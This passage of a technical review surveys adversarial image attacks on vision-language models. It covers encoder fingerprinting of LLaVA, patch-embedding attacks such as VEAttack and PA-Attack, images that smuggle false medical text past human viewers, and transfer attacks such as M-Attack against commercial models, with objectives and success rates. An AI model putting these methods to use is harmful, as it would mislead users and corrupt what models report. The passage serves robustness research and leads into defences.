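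The missing budget is a particular problem for the targeted attack. Lei and colleagues report that raising the embedding term's weight from 2 to 5 made the perturbations noticeable, and that removing the image-quality term made the altered images look clearly different from the originals. Without a value for ε, readers can't tell how much of the high success rate comes from larger pixel changes.

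Comparisons within one study are safer. In the weakest-layer experiments, full fine-tuning left the DINO models somewhat less vulnerable than LoRA or AdaptFormer did, but made practically no difference for the MAE and AugReg models. Full fine-tuning helped much more against the weaker first-layer pattern, which caused error rates of 23.0% on fully fine-tuned DINO models and 48.7% on those adapted with LoRA.

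Video encoders show a similar pattern. In *From Pretrain to Pain*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used one public video encoder to attack four models that find when an action starts and ends. Three used the encoder frozen, and the fourth fine-tuned it. At ε = 8/255, a basic attack cut the average score of the frozen models from 50.0 to 7.6, and that of the fine-tuned model from 53.2 to 21.1. A stronger attack at the same ε left the frozen models at 0.3 and the fine-tuned one at 4.1. A developer who tests a fine-tuned model only against a basic attack could overestimate its protection.

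This may also help explain why Pulfer and colleagues found full fine-tuning so effective. After full fine-tuning on ImageNet, their MAE model kept 87.3% accuracy under attack, while the MAE models in the weakest-layer experiments kept about 5%. They typically changed a pixel by about 2.5 brightness levels, whereas the weakest-layer attack allowed changes of up to 10. They also disturbed the encoder's final embeddings, and fine-tuning changes the weights most in the final layers. Their model also had far more fine-tuning. Attacking the first layers of their ImageNet model with a budget of 10/255 would show whether it resisted because of its extra training or because the original attack was weak.

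## Attacking LLaVA and similar models through the vision encoder

A vision-language model has a far larger head than most of the targets so far, and its answer also depends on a question that the attacker may not get to choose. Fu and colleagues tested whether knowledge of the encoder still helps here. They identified the encoder of LLaVA-1.5-13B with PEI, then used that encoder to make misleading images.

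### Identifying LLaVA's encoder

On a classifier, PEI counts how often a synthetic image gets the same label as the photograph it imitates. LLaVA doesn't return labels, so Fu and colleagues showed it both images and asked it to rate their similarity from 0 to 1. The rating could depend on which image comes first, so they asked in both orders and took the average:

s(x, y) = ½ · [q(x, y) + q(y, x)]

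Here q(x, y) is LLaVA's rating when x comes first. A candidate's PEI score is the average of s over its 50 synthetic images, and the z-score and threshold are the same as before. The attack needs 700 questions for seven candidates, and the service must accept two images at once.

| Candidate | Score | z | z without the true encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.57 | −1.31 | −1.62 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 1.52 |
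| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.61 | −0.37 | −0.09 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336px, the true encoder | 0.73 | 1.88 | – |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.62 | −0.23 | 0.13 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.61 | −0.37 | −0.09 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.15 |

Only the true encoder passed the threshold of 1.7. CLIP ViT-L/14 has the same architecture as the true encoder but takes smaller images, and it scored no higher than the OpenCLIP encoders, which a different group trained. When Fu and colleagues removed the true encoder from the list of candidates, none passed, so the attack correctly identified no encoder.

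The true encoder's lead over the runner-up is only 0.07, though. That is less than the spread among the wrong candidates, whose images had average similarities of 0.57 to 0.66 on LLaVA. The removal test is also a single trial. Under the normal model used earlier, six wrong candidates would produce no false alarm 88% of the time, so one correct answer of "none" is weak evidence that the method avoids mistakes on vision-language models.

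### False medical text in harmless-looking images

Once they had the encoder, Fu and colleagues made an image containing false health information in plain text. They then searched for another image with nearly the same embedding by minimizing the same squared distance as in PEI. The resulting images look like harmless mosaics to people, who could pass them on without noticing anything wrong, but LLaVA extracted the false medical text from them.

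The paper shows two examples and gives no success rate. For each target text, Fu and colleagues made 16 images and kept the one that worked best, so the examples show only that the attack can succeed. They also didn't test images made with the wrong encoder, so it's unclear how much identifying the encoder contributed.

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, measured success rates for almost the same objective on four other models. They randomly paired 1,000 photographs with 1,000 targets and changed each original, within a perturbation budget, to bring its embedding closer to its target's. A separate language model judged whether the resulting description matched the target's content. A second, untargeted attack pushed the embedding away from the original and succeeded if the judge found that the description's meaning had changed.

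| Model | Targeted, ε = 13/255 | Targeted, ε = 51/255 | Untargeted, ε = 13/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

Making a model describe an image incorrectly was far easier than making it describe a chosen scene. Phi-3.5-Vision almost never gave the target description, even when the attack could change each pixel by a fifth of the full brightness range. Either the attack never brought the embeddings close together, or the language model gave a different answer even when they were close. Measuring the final distance between the embeddings would show which happened.

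The untargeted rates need a control with random noise, which Zini and colleagues don't report. In the experiment by Abdelkader and colleagues, noise alone accounted for about half of the errors an attack added, and their perturbation budget was smaller.

Attacking the encoder alone also takes much less compute. The encoder contains between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in these four models. On Qwen2.5-VL, Zini and colleagues' encoder attack took about 100 seconds per image, while an attack through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success.

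### Patches instead of the summary vector

CLIP outputs a summary vector for the whole image, called the class token, and one vector for each patch. LLaVA uses only the patch vectors, but some earlier attacks targeted the class token.

One of these is a variant of AttackVLM. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original version, in which the attacker doesn't have the target's encoder and uses other public models to steer images towards a chosen description. In later papers, the attacker has the target's own encoder and tries to push the class token away from its original position. The AttackVLM results in the comparisons below are for this later variant.

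*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attacked the patch vectors directly by reducing the cosine similarity between their original and altered versions. On LLaVA-1.5-7B with ε = 2/255, attacking only the class token cut the captioning score on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, from 115.5 to 43.6. Attacking only the patches cut it to 10.8, and attacking both cut it to 22.0. Pulfer and colleagues found the same order of effectiveness for classifiers built on DINOv2.

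Mei and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. Suppose the attack changes the class token by a vector of length D, and consider a single attention layer in which every token draws about equally on all the others. With n patches, each patch vector then changes by at most about 3D/(n + 1). The lengths of n such changes combine to

√n · 3D/(n + 1) ≈ 3D/√n

With 256 patches this is about 0.19D, so less than a fifth of the change reaches the vectors that LLaVA uses. Real encoders have many layers and uneven attention, so the experiment is better evidence than the bound.

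A second bound concerns the projector between the encoder and the language model. If the projector is a matrix W whose smallest singular value is σ, then

‖change after the projector‖ ≥ σ · ‖change in the patch vectors‖

Mei and colleagues measured σ at about 0.6 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, so a linear projector with that value would preserve at least about 60% of the change. LLaVA-1.5's projector has two layers with a nonlinear step between them, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply. Even if it did, it would show only that the language model receives a different input, and the model could still give the same answer.

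For comparison, Mei and colleagues ran a standard white-box attack that computes gradients through all of LLaVA-1.5-7B and targets one task at a time. The table shows the scores after attack at ε = 4/255. VQAv2 and OK-VQA are sets of questions about photographs.

| Attack | COCO captions | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 74.5 | 58.9 |
| Whole model, aimed at COCO captions | 13.1 | 45.9 | 25.7 |
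| Whole model, aimed at VQAv2 | 58.5 | 25.3 | 41.7 |
| Whole model, aimed at OK-VQA | 43.8 | 53.3 | 14.6 |
| Encoder only | 7.1 | 38.4 | 21.9 |

VEAttack, which uses only the encoder, did more damage than any white-box attack aimed at a different task, but on the two question sets it did less than the white-box attack aimed at each set. An attacker who doesn't know what users will ask would therefore do better with the encoder alone than by guessing the task. Similarly, an attacker facing a frozen classifier does better with no head than with the wrong one. A stronger white-box attack also beat VEAttack on captions, leaving a score of 3.1, but it took 42 hours of computing for the full COCO test, compared with 8.5 for VEAttack.

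### The three parts of PA-Attack

*PA-Attack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, adds three things to the patch attack. The group argues that pushing an image's embedding away from its starting point, without a target, mostly changes a few patches. The resulting caption may get the main object wrong but keep other details, and the model still answers questions about those details correctly.

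The first addition gives the attack a destination. The attacker runs 3,000 unrelated photographs through the encoder, sorts the results into 20 clusters and averages each cluster to get a "prototype". For each image to be attacked, the attacker picks the prototype least like it and steers the patch vectors towards that prototype as well as away from their original values. The attack maximizes

J(x′) = Σⱼ wⱼ · [cos(f(x′)ⱼ, pⱼ) − cos(f(x′)ⱼ, f(x)ⱼ)]

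where f(x)ⱼ is the vector for patch j, pⱼ is the matching part of the prototype and wⱼ is a weight.

In the earlier two-number example, (1.5, −0.5) and (−1.5, 0.5) both have a cosine similarity of zero to the cat's embedding, but only the first makes head A answer "dog". With a prototype at (2, −1), J is 0.99 for the first and −0.99 for the second, so optimizing J now steers the attack toward one of them.

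The second addition is to weight patches by importance. Many patches in a photograph, such as plain sky, contribute little to the answer, and LLaVA keeps much of its performance when half the patches are missing. The attacker estimates each patch's importance from aⱼ, the class token's attention to it in a middle layer of the encoder, and sets the weight wⱼ in proportion to exp(20·aⱼ). With 256 patches, the average attention is about 0.004, and a patch with attention of 0.10 would get about seven times the weight of an average one.

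The encoder's attention changes as the image changes, so weights computed from the original photograph no longer match it. In the third addition, the attacker recomputes the weights a third of the way through the attack and uses the new ones for the rest.

Mei and colleagues tested the parts on LLaVA-1.5-7B at ε = 4/255. The table gives the score reduction rate, which is one minus the ratio of the score under attack to the score on clean images. TextVQA contains questions about text in photographs.

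| Version | COCO captions | TextVQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch attack alone, 100 steps | 93.8% | 72.8% | 48.4% |
| Patch attack alone, 150 steps | 94.8% | 77.9% | 48.8% |
| With prototypes and weights, 150 steps | 96.2% | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| With recomputed weights, 150 steps | 96.5% | 86.3% | 56.4% |

The additions make little difference for captions, where the simpler attack had already eliminated nearly all of the score. They add about 8 percentage points on each question set over the simpler attack at 150 steps. On TextVQA, more than a third of the total gain came from the extra 50 steps.

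Any general destination seems to work about as well as the chosen prototype. Steering towards the average of the guidance photographs gave a mean reduction of 81.8% over three benchmarks, and steering towards the least similar prototype gave 82.9%. Prototypes made from scanned documents or science diagrams did almost as well as those made from photographs, so an attacker doesn't need images like the ones that users will submit. But a destination too close to the original image can weaken the attack. When Mei and colleagues steered towards the most similar single photograph, the reduction on COCO fell to 64.6%, well below that of the patch attack with no destination.

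### Results on three models

Mei and colleagues ran PA-Attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and OpenFlamingo-9B, an older open model. These are the scores that remained for LLaVA-1.5-7B at ε = 2/255:

| Benchmark | No attack | AttackVLM variant | VEAttack | PA-Attack | Reduction by PA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 115.5 | 41.3 | 10.8 | 6.1 | 94.7% |
| Flickr30k captions | 77.5 | 30.2 | 10.7 | 4.7 | 93.9% |
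| TextVQA | 37.1 | 19.7 | 13.8 | 8.3 | 77.6% |
| VQAv2 | 74.5 | 55.1 | 42.9 | 33.9 | 54.5% |
| POPE | 84.5 | 69.0 | 47.5 | 29.6 | 65.0% |

The captioning score, CIDEr, rewards a caption for sharing distinctive phrases with captions that people wrote for the same image, and it can exceed 100. The reduction on COCO is

1 − 6.1/115.5 = 0.947

or 94.7%. A score of 6.1 means that the model's captions have almost nothing in common with the human ones.

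Averaging the reductions over the five benchmarks gives one figure for each model and budget:

| Model | ε | AttackVLM variant | VEAttack | PA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2/255 | 43.3% | 65.2% | 77.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4/255 | 54.5% | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2/255 | 45.3% | 67.1% | 77.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 4/255 | 56.6% | 72.4% | 79.8% |
| OpenFlamingo-9B | 2/255 | 46.1% | 52.3% | 63.4% |
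| OpenFlamingo-9B | 4/255 | 59.8% | 61.5% | 66.4% |

The abstract gives its main figure, 75.1%, without a perturbation budget, but the figure matches the average of PA-Attack's three results at ε = 4/255. The average at 2/255 is 72.6%. The 13B version of LLaVA lost as much as the 7B version, so the larger language model gave no protection.

The POPE scores probably make LLaVA's answers under attack look worse than they were. POPE questions ask whether an object is in the picture, and the F1 score combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects that get a "yes". Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, half of them about objects that are present, and says "yes" to 100 of the present objects and 40 of the absent ones. Its F1 score is 31, close to LLaVA's score under attack, yet 56% of its answers are correct. A model that can no longer recognize the objects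 and mostly answers "no" would get a similar score.

### Why answers hold up better than captions

Unlike a caption, which depends entirely on the image, an answer can often be based partly on the question. Mei and colleagues describe a failed attack in which the user asks what colour a zebra is. The language model can answer correctly however badly the attack has damaged the image, because its training text describes zebras as black and white.

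We can roughly estimate how often this happens from the VQAv2 scores. OpenFlamingo scored 48.5 without an attack and LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 74.5, but PA-Attack at ε = 2/255 reduced them to 33.0 and 33.9. Larger budgets lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score only slightly further, to 32.5 at 4/255 and 31.9 at 8/255. Perhaps these models can get about 32 points from the questions alone. If so, removing everything the image contributed would reduce OpenFlamingo's score by 34% and LLaVA's by 57%, close to the actual reductions of 32% and 54.5% at 2/255. By this estimate, PA-Attack removed nearly all of the useful visual information from both models, and OpenFlamingo's lower average in the table is partly due to how little it used the image to begin with.

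The white-box attack aimed at VQAv2 lowered the score to 25.3, so scores can fall below 32. An image that points to a wrong answer can lower the score more than one with no usable content.

The reported drop also depends on the benchmark. The 75.7% drop in question answering in VEAttack's abstract is for TextVQA. The drop on VQAv2 was 45.2% at the same budget. TextVQA questions are about printed text in images, and they are harder to answer without seeing that text.

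Mei and colleagues also looked for a cause in LLaVA's attention. The average attention from its output to the image was 0.10 when it wrote captions and 0.08 when it answered questions. Attention to the user's instruction was 0.35 for captions and 0.47 for questions. These differences fit the explanation, but the difference in attention to the image is small.

In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how a language model can override a damaged image. They altered 200 photographs to try to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B write "A coconut", and tracked how highly each layer ranked "coconut" among 152,064 possible tokens. The attack worked on 38 photographs. Where the image enters the language model, "coconut" was 5,724 places above its normal rank for those photographs and 3,619 places above it for a sample of those on which the attack failed. By the last layer, it was still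 3,754 places above its normal rank for the first group, but 1,580 places below it for the second. Photographs of trucks and trains were among the most vulnerable, while the attack failed on every photograph of a bird or a bed.

From this, Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the language model, rather than the encoder, determines whether an attack succeeds. Their evidence is suggestive at best. They tested one model with one target caption and didn't intervene in the layers to test for causation. They also assigned photographs to the resistant group because the first stage of the attack, on the encoder alone, had worked poorly on them. The two groups therefore already differed at the encoder, so it is hard to attribute the whole difference in outcome to the language model.

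### How much the exact encoder matters

All of these attacks except Zhao and colleagues' original one use the target's own encoder. Mei and colleagues also tested VEAttack images on models with other encoders, raising the budget to ε = 16/255 to give the attack a better chance. The table gives COCO captioning scores, and the entry for CLIP on LLaVA-1.5-7B used ε = 8/255.

| Encoder used to make the images | LLaVA-1.5-7B | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
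|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, used by LLaVA | 3.7 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| mPLUG-Owl2's encoder | 114.5 | 9.1 | 131.8 |
| Qwen-VL's encoder | 119.4 | 128.3 | 19.3 |

The attack cut the captioning score by at least 86% when it used the target model's own encoder, but by at most 6% when it used a different one. LLaVA scored slightly higher than normal on images made with Qwen-VL's encoder, probably because the tests used different samples of photographs. The choice of encoder mattered much less in model extraction, where a copy built on CLIP still agreed with a ResNet-50 service on most CIFAR-10 images.

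MiniGPT-4 was an exception. Attack images made using CLIP cut its score from 96.7 to 55.2, even though it uses a different encoder, from the BLIP-2 model. So an attacker with the wrong encoder can sometimes do serious damage, but we can't predict when from these results.

Mei and colleagues suggest that further training has made the encoders in larger vision-language models very different from public ones such as CLIP. If they are right, knowing which public encoder a developer started from may not be enough for an attack. The attacker would need the encoder as deployed, which anyone can download for an open model but not for a closed one.

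### Smaller effects on newer models

LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo both date from 2023. Mei and colleagues also attacked two newer models, InternVL2-8B (2024) and Qwen3-VL-8B (2025), with a larger perturbation budget of ε = 8/255 and twice as many steps. RealWorldQA contains practical questions about everyday scenes, and ODinW-13 tests object detection.

| Model and benchmark | No attack | VEAttack | PA-Attack | Reduction by PA-Attack |
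|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, RealWorldQA | 73.3 | 58.2 | 57.0 | 22% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, ODinW-13 | 35.5 | 14.4 | 9.8 | 72% |
| InternVL2-8B, RealWorldQA | 62.5 | 46.4 | 43.4 | 31% |
| InternVL2-8B, POPE | 88.6 | 63.8 | 64.8 | 27% |

The average reduction was 38.0%, about half of what PA-Attack achieved on LLaVA-1.5 with a quarter of the budget. The three results other than object detection average only 27%. PA-Attack also lost most of its advantage over VEAttack, which did slightly more damage on POPE.

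Some of the drop comes from the change of benchmarks, since the attack did best on captioning and the new set has no captioning test. On POPE, the only benchmark in both experiments, PA-Attack reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's score by 65% at ε = 2/255 and InternVL2's by 27% at the larger ε = 8/255, so at least one newer model does seem harder to attack.

The experiment doesn't show why the attack works less well on these models. Their encoders are different and may be more robust, or their language models may be better at working from damaged input. The attack could also suit them less well because Mei and colleagues chose settings such as the number of prototypes on LLaVA-1.5. Repeating that tuning on Qwen3-VL would show how much of the resistance comes from the model. Until then, the lower figures are better read as results for an attack designed for CLIP than as the most an attacker could achieve.

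The attack raised Qwen3-VL's error rate on RealWorldQA from 26.7% to 43.0%, and the model's object detection almost stopped working. It would therefore do more harm to a product that locates objects in users' photographs than to one that answers general questions about them. Image descriptions may be at similar risk. Zini and colleagues changed the meaning of 93.7% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's descriptions at ε = 13/255, though that model is smaller and older than Qwen3-VL-8B, and they used a larger perturbation budget.

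## Attacking vision-language models when the encoder is unknown

Attackers who don't know a target's encoder have to compute a misleading image on other public encoders and hope that it transfers. According to Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, the attack succeeds only if the image changes the embedding that the target's encoder produces and the changed embedding then changes what the language model writes. Both steps are uncertain for these attackers, whereas an attacker who has the encoder can check the embedding before sending the image.

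### How little encoders agree on what matters in an image

Zhang and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer poorly because different encoders rely on different parts of an image. They ranked the patches of each image by importance to each model, took the top 20%, and compared these sets between models using intersection over union, the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either.

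| Models compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| SigLIP (Google's encoder) and CLIP-L | 0.156 |
| SigLIP and CLIP-B | 0.095 |
| LLaVA and CLIP-L | 0.112 |
| LLaVA and a map based on the image's caption | 0.223 |

Two random selections of 20% of the patches would share 4% of all patches and together cover 36%, for an overlap of about 0.11. The overlap of 0.156 between SigLIP and CLIP-L means that they share 27% of their top patches, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

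However, these figures don't explain transfer very well. LLaVA's encoder is a version of CLIP-L, and CLIP-L is the best encoder for attacking LLaVA in the same paper, yet the two models agree no more than chance. The language model receives the altered patch vectors whether or not the two models rank the patches alike.

The caption-based map marks the patches that CLIP associates with a description of the image. It agrees best with LLaVA, and hiding the marked patches changed captions more than hiding random patches. Zhang and colleagues therefore aim their attack at the marked patches.

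### Spending the budget on the patches that match the caption

Grounding-Driven Attack first gets a one-sentence caption from GPT-4o and computes the map M. It then gives each pixel its own budget:

ε(i, j) = r·ε + (1 − r)·ε·R² · M(i, j)/ΣM

R² is the number of pixels, and r is the share of the budget that the attack spreads evenly. Within these limits, the attack pushes the image's embedding away from the embeddings of the caption and the original image. It also pushes the vectors of the patches that match each noun away from their original values.

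The paper gives ε = 8/255 and r = 0.2. If the map marks a fifth of the image evenly and nothing else, each marked pixel can change by up to 1.6 + 5 × 6.4 = 33.6 brightness levels, and every other pixel by up to 1.6. So 8/255 is the average of the per-pixel limits in this attack, whereas in the older attacks it is the limit for every pixel.

The next table compares the new attack with three older encoder attacks, all computed on CLIP-L. The attacked models described photographs in one sentence, and an attack succeeded if a separate vision-language model judged that the description no longer matched the original image.

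| Target | Target's encoder | Three older attacks | Grounding-Driven Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP-L | 97–99.8% | 99.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CLIP-L | 38–46% | 55.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | InternViT | 24–32% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Its own | 24–31% | 39.0% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 26–28% | 38.6% |
| Kimi-VL | MoonViT | 22–28% | 33.2% |

Some of these descriptions would have been wrong without an attack. The paper doesn't give the error rate for captions without an attack, but the weakest attack it tested scored 13% to 19% on the last five models, so that error rate is probably no higher for them.

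Much of the improvement over older attacks comes from spreading the budget unevenly. When Zhang and colleagues spread it evenly, the success rate fell to 48.8% on LLaVA and 31.2% on Qwen2.5-VL, close to that of the best older attack, VT-Attack (46.0% and 31.4%).

LLaVA's result is surprisingly low for a model attacked through its own encoder. LLaVA-1.5 uses the 336-pixel version of CLIP-L, but the paper identifies the surrogate only as "CLIP ViT-L/14". If this was the 224-pixel version, the attacker used a similar encoder rather than LLaVA's own. Fu and colleagues' PEI results for LLaVA suggest that this difference matters. OpenFlamingo, which does use the 224-pixel version, was also the only model the attack fooled almost every time.

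Attacks on LLaVA succeeded less often with less similar encoders. The success rate was 36.6% with CLIP-B/16, 34.2% with SigLIP and 19.6% with DINOv2. The DINOv2 rate is hardly higher than that of the weakest attack using CLIP-L.

### One surrogate or three

With CLIP-L as the only surrogate, Grounding-Driven Attack succeeded on 16.6% of images against GPT-4o and 12.4% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Doubling the perturbation budget to 16/255 raised success to at most about 20%.

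Zhang and colleagues then computed the attack on three CLIP encoders together and varied the input randomly at each step. The success rate rose to 80.0% on GPT-4o, 66.8% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% on GPT-5.4. With the same two changes, VT-Attack succeeded between 58% and 64% of the time. Using several surrogates and varied inputs therefore helped far more than a larger budget, and mattered more than which of the two attacks was used. Newer models have superseded all three targets.

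The results on other tasks are less reliable. On TextVQA's questions about printed text, Kimi-VL failed on 8% of unaltered images and on 51% to 56% under each of eight attacks, including some that had barely affected its captions. Such a uniform increase suggests a cause other than the perturbations. All the attacks may have shrunk the photographs to the surrogate's input size, making small print harder to read. Testing Kimi-VL on images that were shrunk but not attacked would settle this.

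Zhang and colleagues also report that GPT-4.1 misdiagnosed 61 of 100 altered chest X-rays. They don't report its error rate on the original X-rays, so it is unclear how many of these errors the attack caused.

### Matching photographs to captions

Retrieval models have the simpler task of finding the caption that belongs to a photograph. *On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks on four of them: ALBEF, TCL, and two versions of CLIP, one with a transformer image encoder and the other with a convolutional one. An attack succeeds when it pushes the correct caption out of first place.

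In this table, the attacker computed every attack on the transformer version of CLIP. The image budget was 2/255, and attacks that altered text could replace one word per caption.

| Attack | Same model | Convolutional CLIP | ALBEF | TCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 69.6% | 5.8% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| One word only | 28.3% | 30.4% | 9.2% | 9.7% |
| SGA (older, image and word) | 99.1% | 38.4% | 12.4% | 14.3% |
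| SA-AET (older, image and word) | 98.7% | 45.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
| SimVLA (new, image and word) | 95.2% | 55.6% | 22.0% | 23.2% |

The image-only attack almost stopped working when the target was a different model. The older combined attacks had higher success rates, but much of their transfer came from the changed word alone. SGA, for example, succeeded on 12.4% of ALBEF's matches, while changing a word without attacking the image succeeded on 9.2%.

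Ren and colleagues' own method, SimVLA, transfers better than the older ones. It uses the image to choose which word to replace, and ignores the word least related to the image when computing the perturbation. It also drops a final round of text changes that SGA and its successors include. Removing that round from SGA made the attack separate images from captions slightly less on ALBEF, the surrogate, but raised its success rate against CLIP from 32.4% to 35.7%, which suggests that an attack can fit its surrogate too closely.

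A larger perturbation budget made up for part of the missing knowledge. With ALBEF as the surrogate and the transformer version of CLIP as the target, SA-AET's success rate rose from 37.8% at 2/255 to 55.2% at 8/255 and 71.3% at 16/255, while SimVLA's rose from 52.5% to 63.3% and 72.2%. Even at 16/255, both methods did worse than they had at 2/255 with CLIP itself as the surrogate, when SA-AET reached 98.7% and SimVLA reached 95.2%. This comparison covers knowledge of the whole model, including its text encoder, so knowing only the image encoder may help less.

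### Steering a commercial model towards a chosen image

The strongest evidence that attackers can do without the encoder comes from M-Attack, which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. It aims to make a model describe photograph x as though it were another image, y. At each step, the attacker takes a random crop of the altered photograph, covering between half and all of it, and enlarges the crop to full size. The attacker then changes the pixels to raise

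(1/m) · Σⱼ cos(fⱼ(crop of x′), fⱼ(y))

where f₁ to fₘ are the surrogate encoders. Here m is 3, and all three are public versions of CLIP. The attacker can also crop y at each step.

Li and colleagues found that matching whole images brought the embeddings closest together on the surrogate models but fooled the target models least often. Cropping the images produced a looser match, but the attacks transferred better. An attacker who has a frozen target's encoder wants the closest match possible, but without that encoder, fitting the surrogates too closely can make the attack transfer worse, as in the retrieval experiments.

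In a test with 100 photographs, M-Attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1. Later work reports that it used a perturbation budget of 16/255. OpenAI has since superseded all three models.

### Results on newer commercial models

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found a weakness in M-Attack. In a vision transformer, shifting a crop by a few pixels changes which pixels fall into each patch, so two crops that mostly overlap can call for almost unrelated changes to the image. Their version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients from K crops before each step. If one crop's gradient has variance σ², and ρ is the average correlation between the crops' errors, the variance of the average is at most

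σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ²

With K = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the bound is 0.19σ². If the errors are correlated, adding crops can't bring it below ρσ². The new version also uses four CLIP encoders instead of three, reuses gradients from earlier steps, and targets two images similar to y as well as y itself.

The table gives success rates at 16/255. FOA-Attack is another successor to M-Attack, which also matches patch vectors.

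| Target | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 44% | 60% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 45% | 61% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 22% | 76% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 87% | 97% | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 97% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 92% | 95% | 88% |

The first three columns use 100 pairs of images and are less reliable than the last. In another experiment by Zhao and colleagues with nominally the same settings, M-Attack-V2 scored 58% on GPT-6 Luna instead of 76%. OpenAI has also updated GPT-6 Astra since these tests.

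The standard for success is fairly loose, since a language model only has to rate the target's description of the altered image as at least 0.3 out of 1 in similarity to a description of y. Zhao and colleagues also checked for keywords that people chose for each y. GPT-6 Astra's answers contained at least half of the keywords for 50% of the images and all of them for 20%. The attack can often put the wrong subject into a description, but it controls the details much less often.

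Newer models aren't consistently harder to fool. M-Attack succeeded at least 93% of the time on GPT-5 but only 40% on GPT-6 Astra. M-Attack-V2 did better on the newer Anthropic model, succeeding 97% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5.5 compared with 67% on Claude 3.7, although a different model judged the older results.

Using several surrogates isn't enough by itself. SGHA-Attack used three CLIP encoders but succeeded at most 4% of the time on these six models, about the same as AttackVLM with one encoder. However, Zhao and colleagues ran SGHA-Attack without its original reference images, which may have weakened it.

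The choice of surrogates also matters. Adding DINOv2 and a small vision-language model raised M-Attack-V2's success on GPT-6 Astra from 60% to 73%. With only two surrogates, success on Claude 3.7 was 70% for a pair of CLIP encoders that use 32-pixel patches, but between 5% and 16% for three pairs that use smaller patches. On GPT-4o, the 32-pixel pair did worst. These results suggest that even partial information about an encoder, such as the patch size that *Steal the Patch Size* recovers, could help an attacker, though they don't establish Claude 3.7's patch size.

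### What the attacker gains from knowing the encoder

Differences between the two attacks may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Mei and colleagues, whose patch attack at 16/255 did almost nothing to most models with a different encoder. The patch attack doesn't aim at any particular content, so the change it produces in one encoder's output may not correspond to anything meaningful in another's. M-Attack moves the photograph towards recognisable content. In successful cases, Zhao and colleagues saw shapes related to y in the perturbation, so the altered photograph may contain a faint picture that any good encoder can detect. OpenAI's o3 sometimes detected the odd marks and zoomed in on them, but still gave an answer close to y.

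A faint picture needs room, which would explain why M-Attack-V2 depends so much on its budget:

| Target | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 58% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% |

By contrast, PA-Attack, which uses the target's own encoder, cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's average benchmark score by 77.1% with a perturbation budget of 2/255. Mei and colleagues also compared it with M-Attack on captioning and question answering, and M-Attack did less damage despite a budget of 16/255. The comparison favours PA-Attack because it only has to make answers worse, whereas M-Attack is designed to make the model produce a particular description. A fairer test would run M-Attack-V2 on an open model at each budget, with and without the model's own encoder among the surrogates.

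For now, knowing the encoder seems to affect how small the perturbation can be more than whether an attack is possible at all. But an attacker who must stay within about 4/255 and doesn't know the encoder would still fail most of the time on four of the five commercial models in the table.

Knowing the encoder also saves computation. PA-Attack takes 150 steps on one encoder, so it needs 150 forward and backward passes per image. M-Attack takes 300 steps on three encoders, or 900 passes, and M-Attack-V2 needs 12,000 with its usual ten crops and four encoders. The encoders differ in size, so these counts are only a rough guide to the computation required. But M-Attack took 22 seconds per image on one consumer graphics card and a two-crop version of M-Attack-V2 took 24, which few attackers would find prohibitive.

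The larger perturbation may be riskier for the attacker, because people can sometimes see it. Zhao and colleagues showed participants 50 images, half of them altered by M-Attack-V2, and asked which were altered. At 16/255, participants picked out 42% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 2% of the originals. At 8/255, they picked out 27% and wrongly flagged 7%.

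## Defences that conceal the encoder or limit what queries reveal

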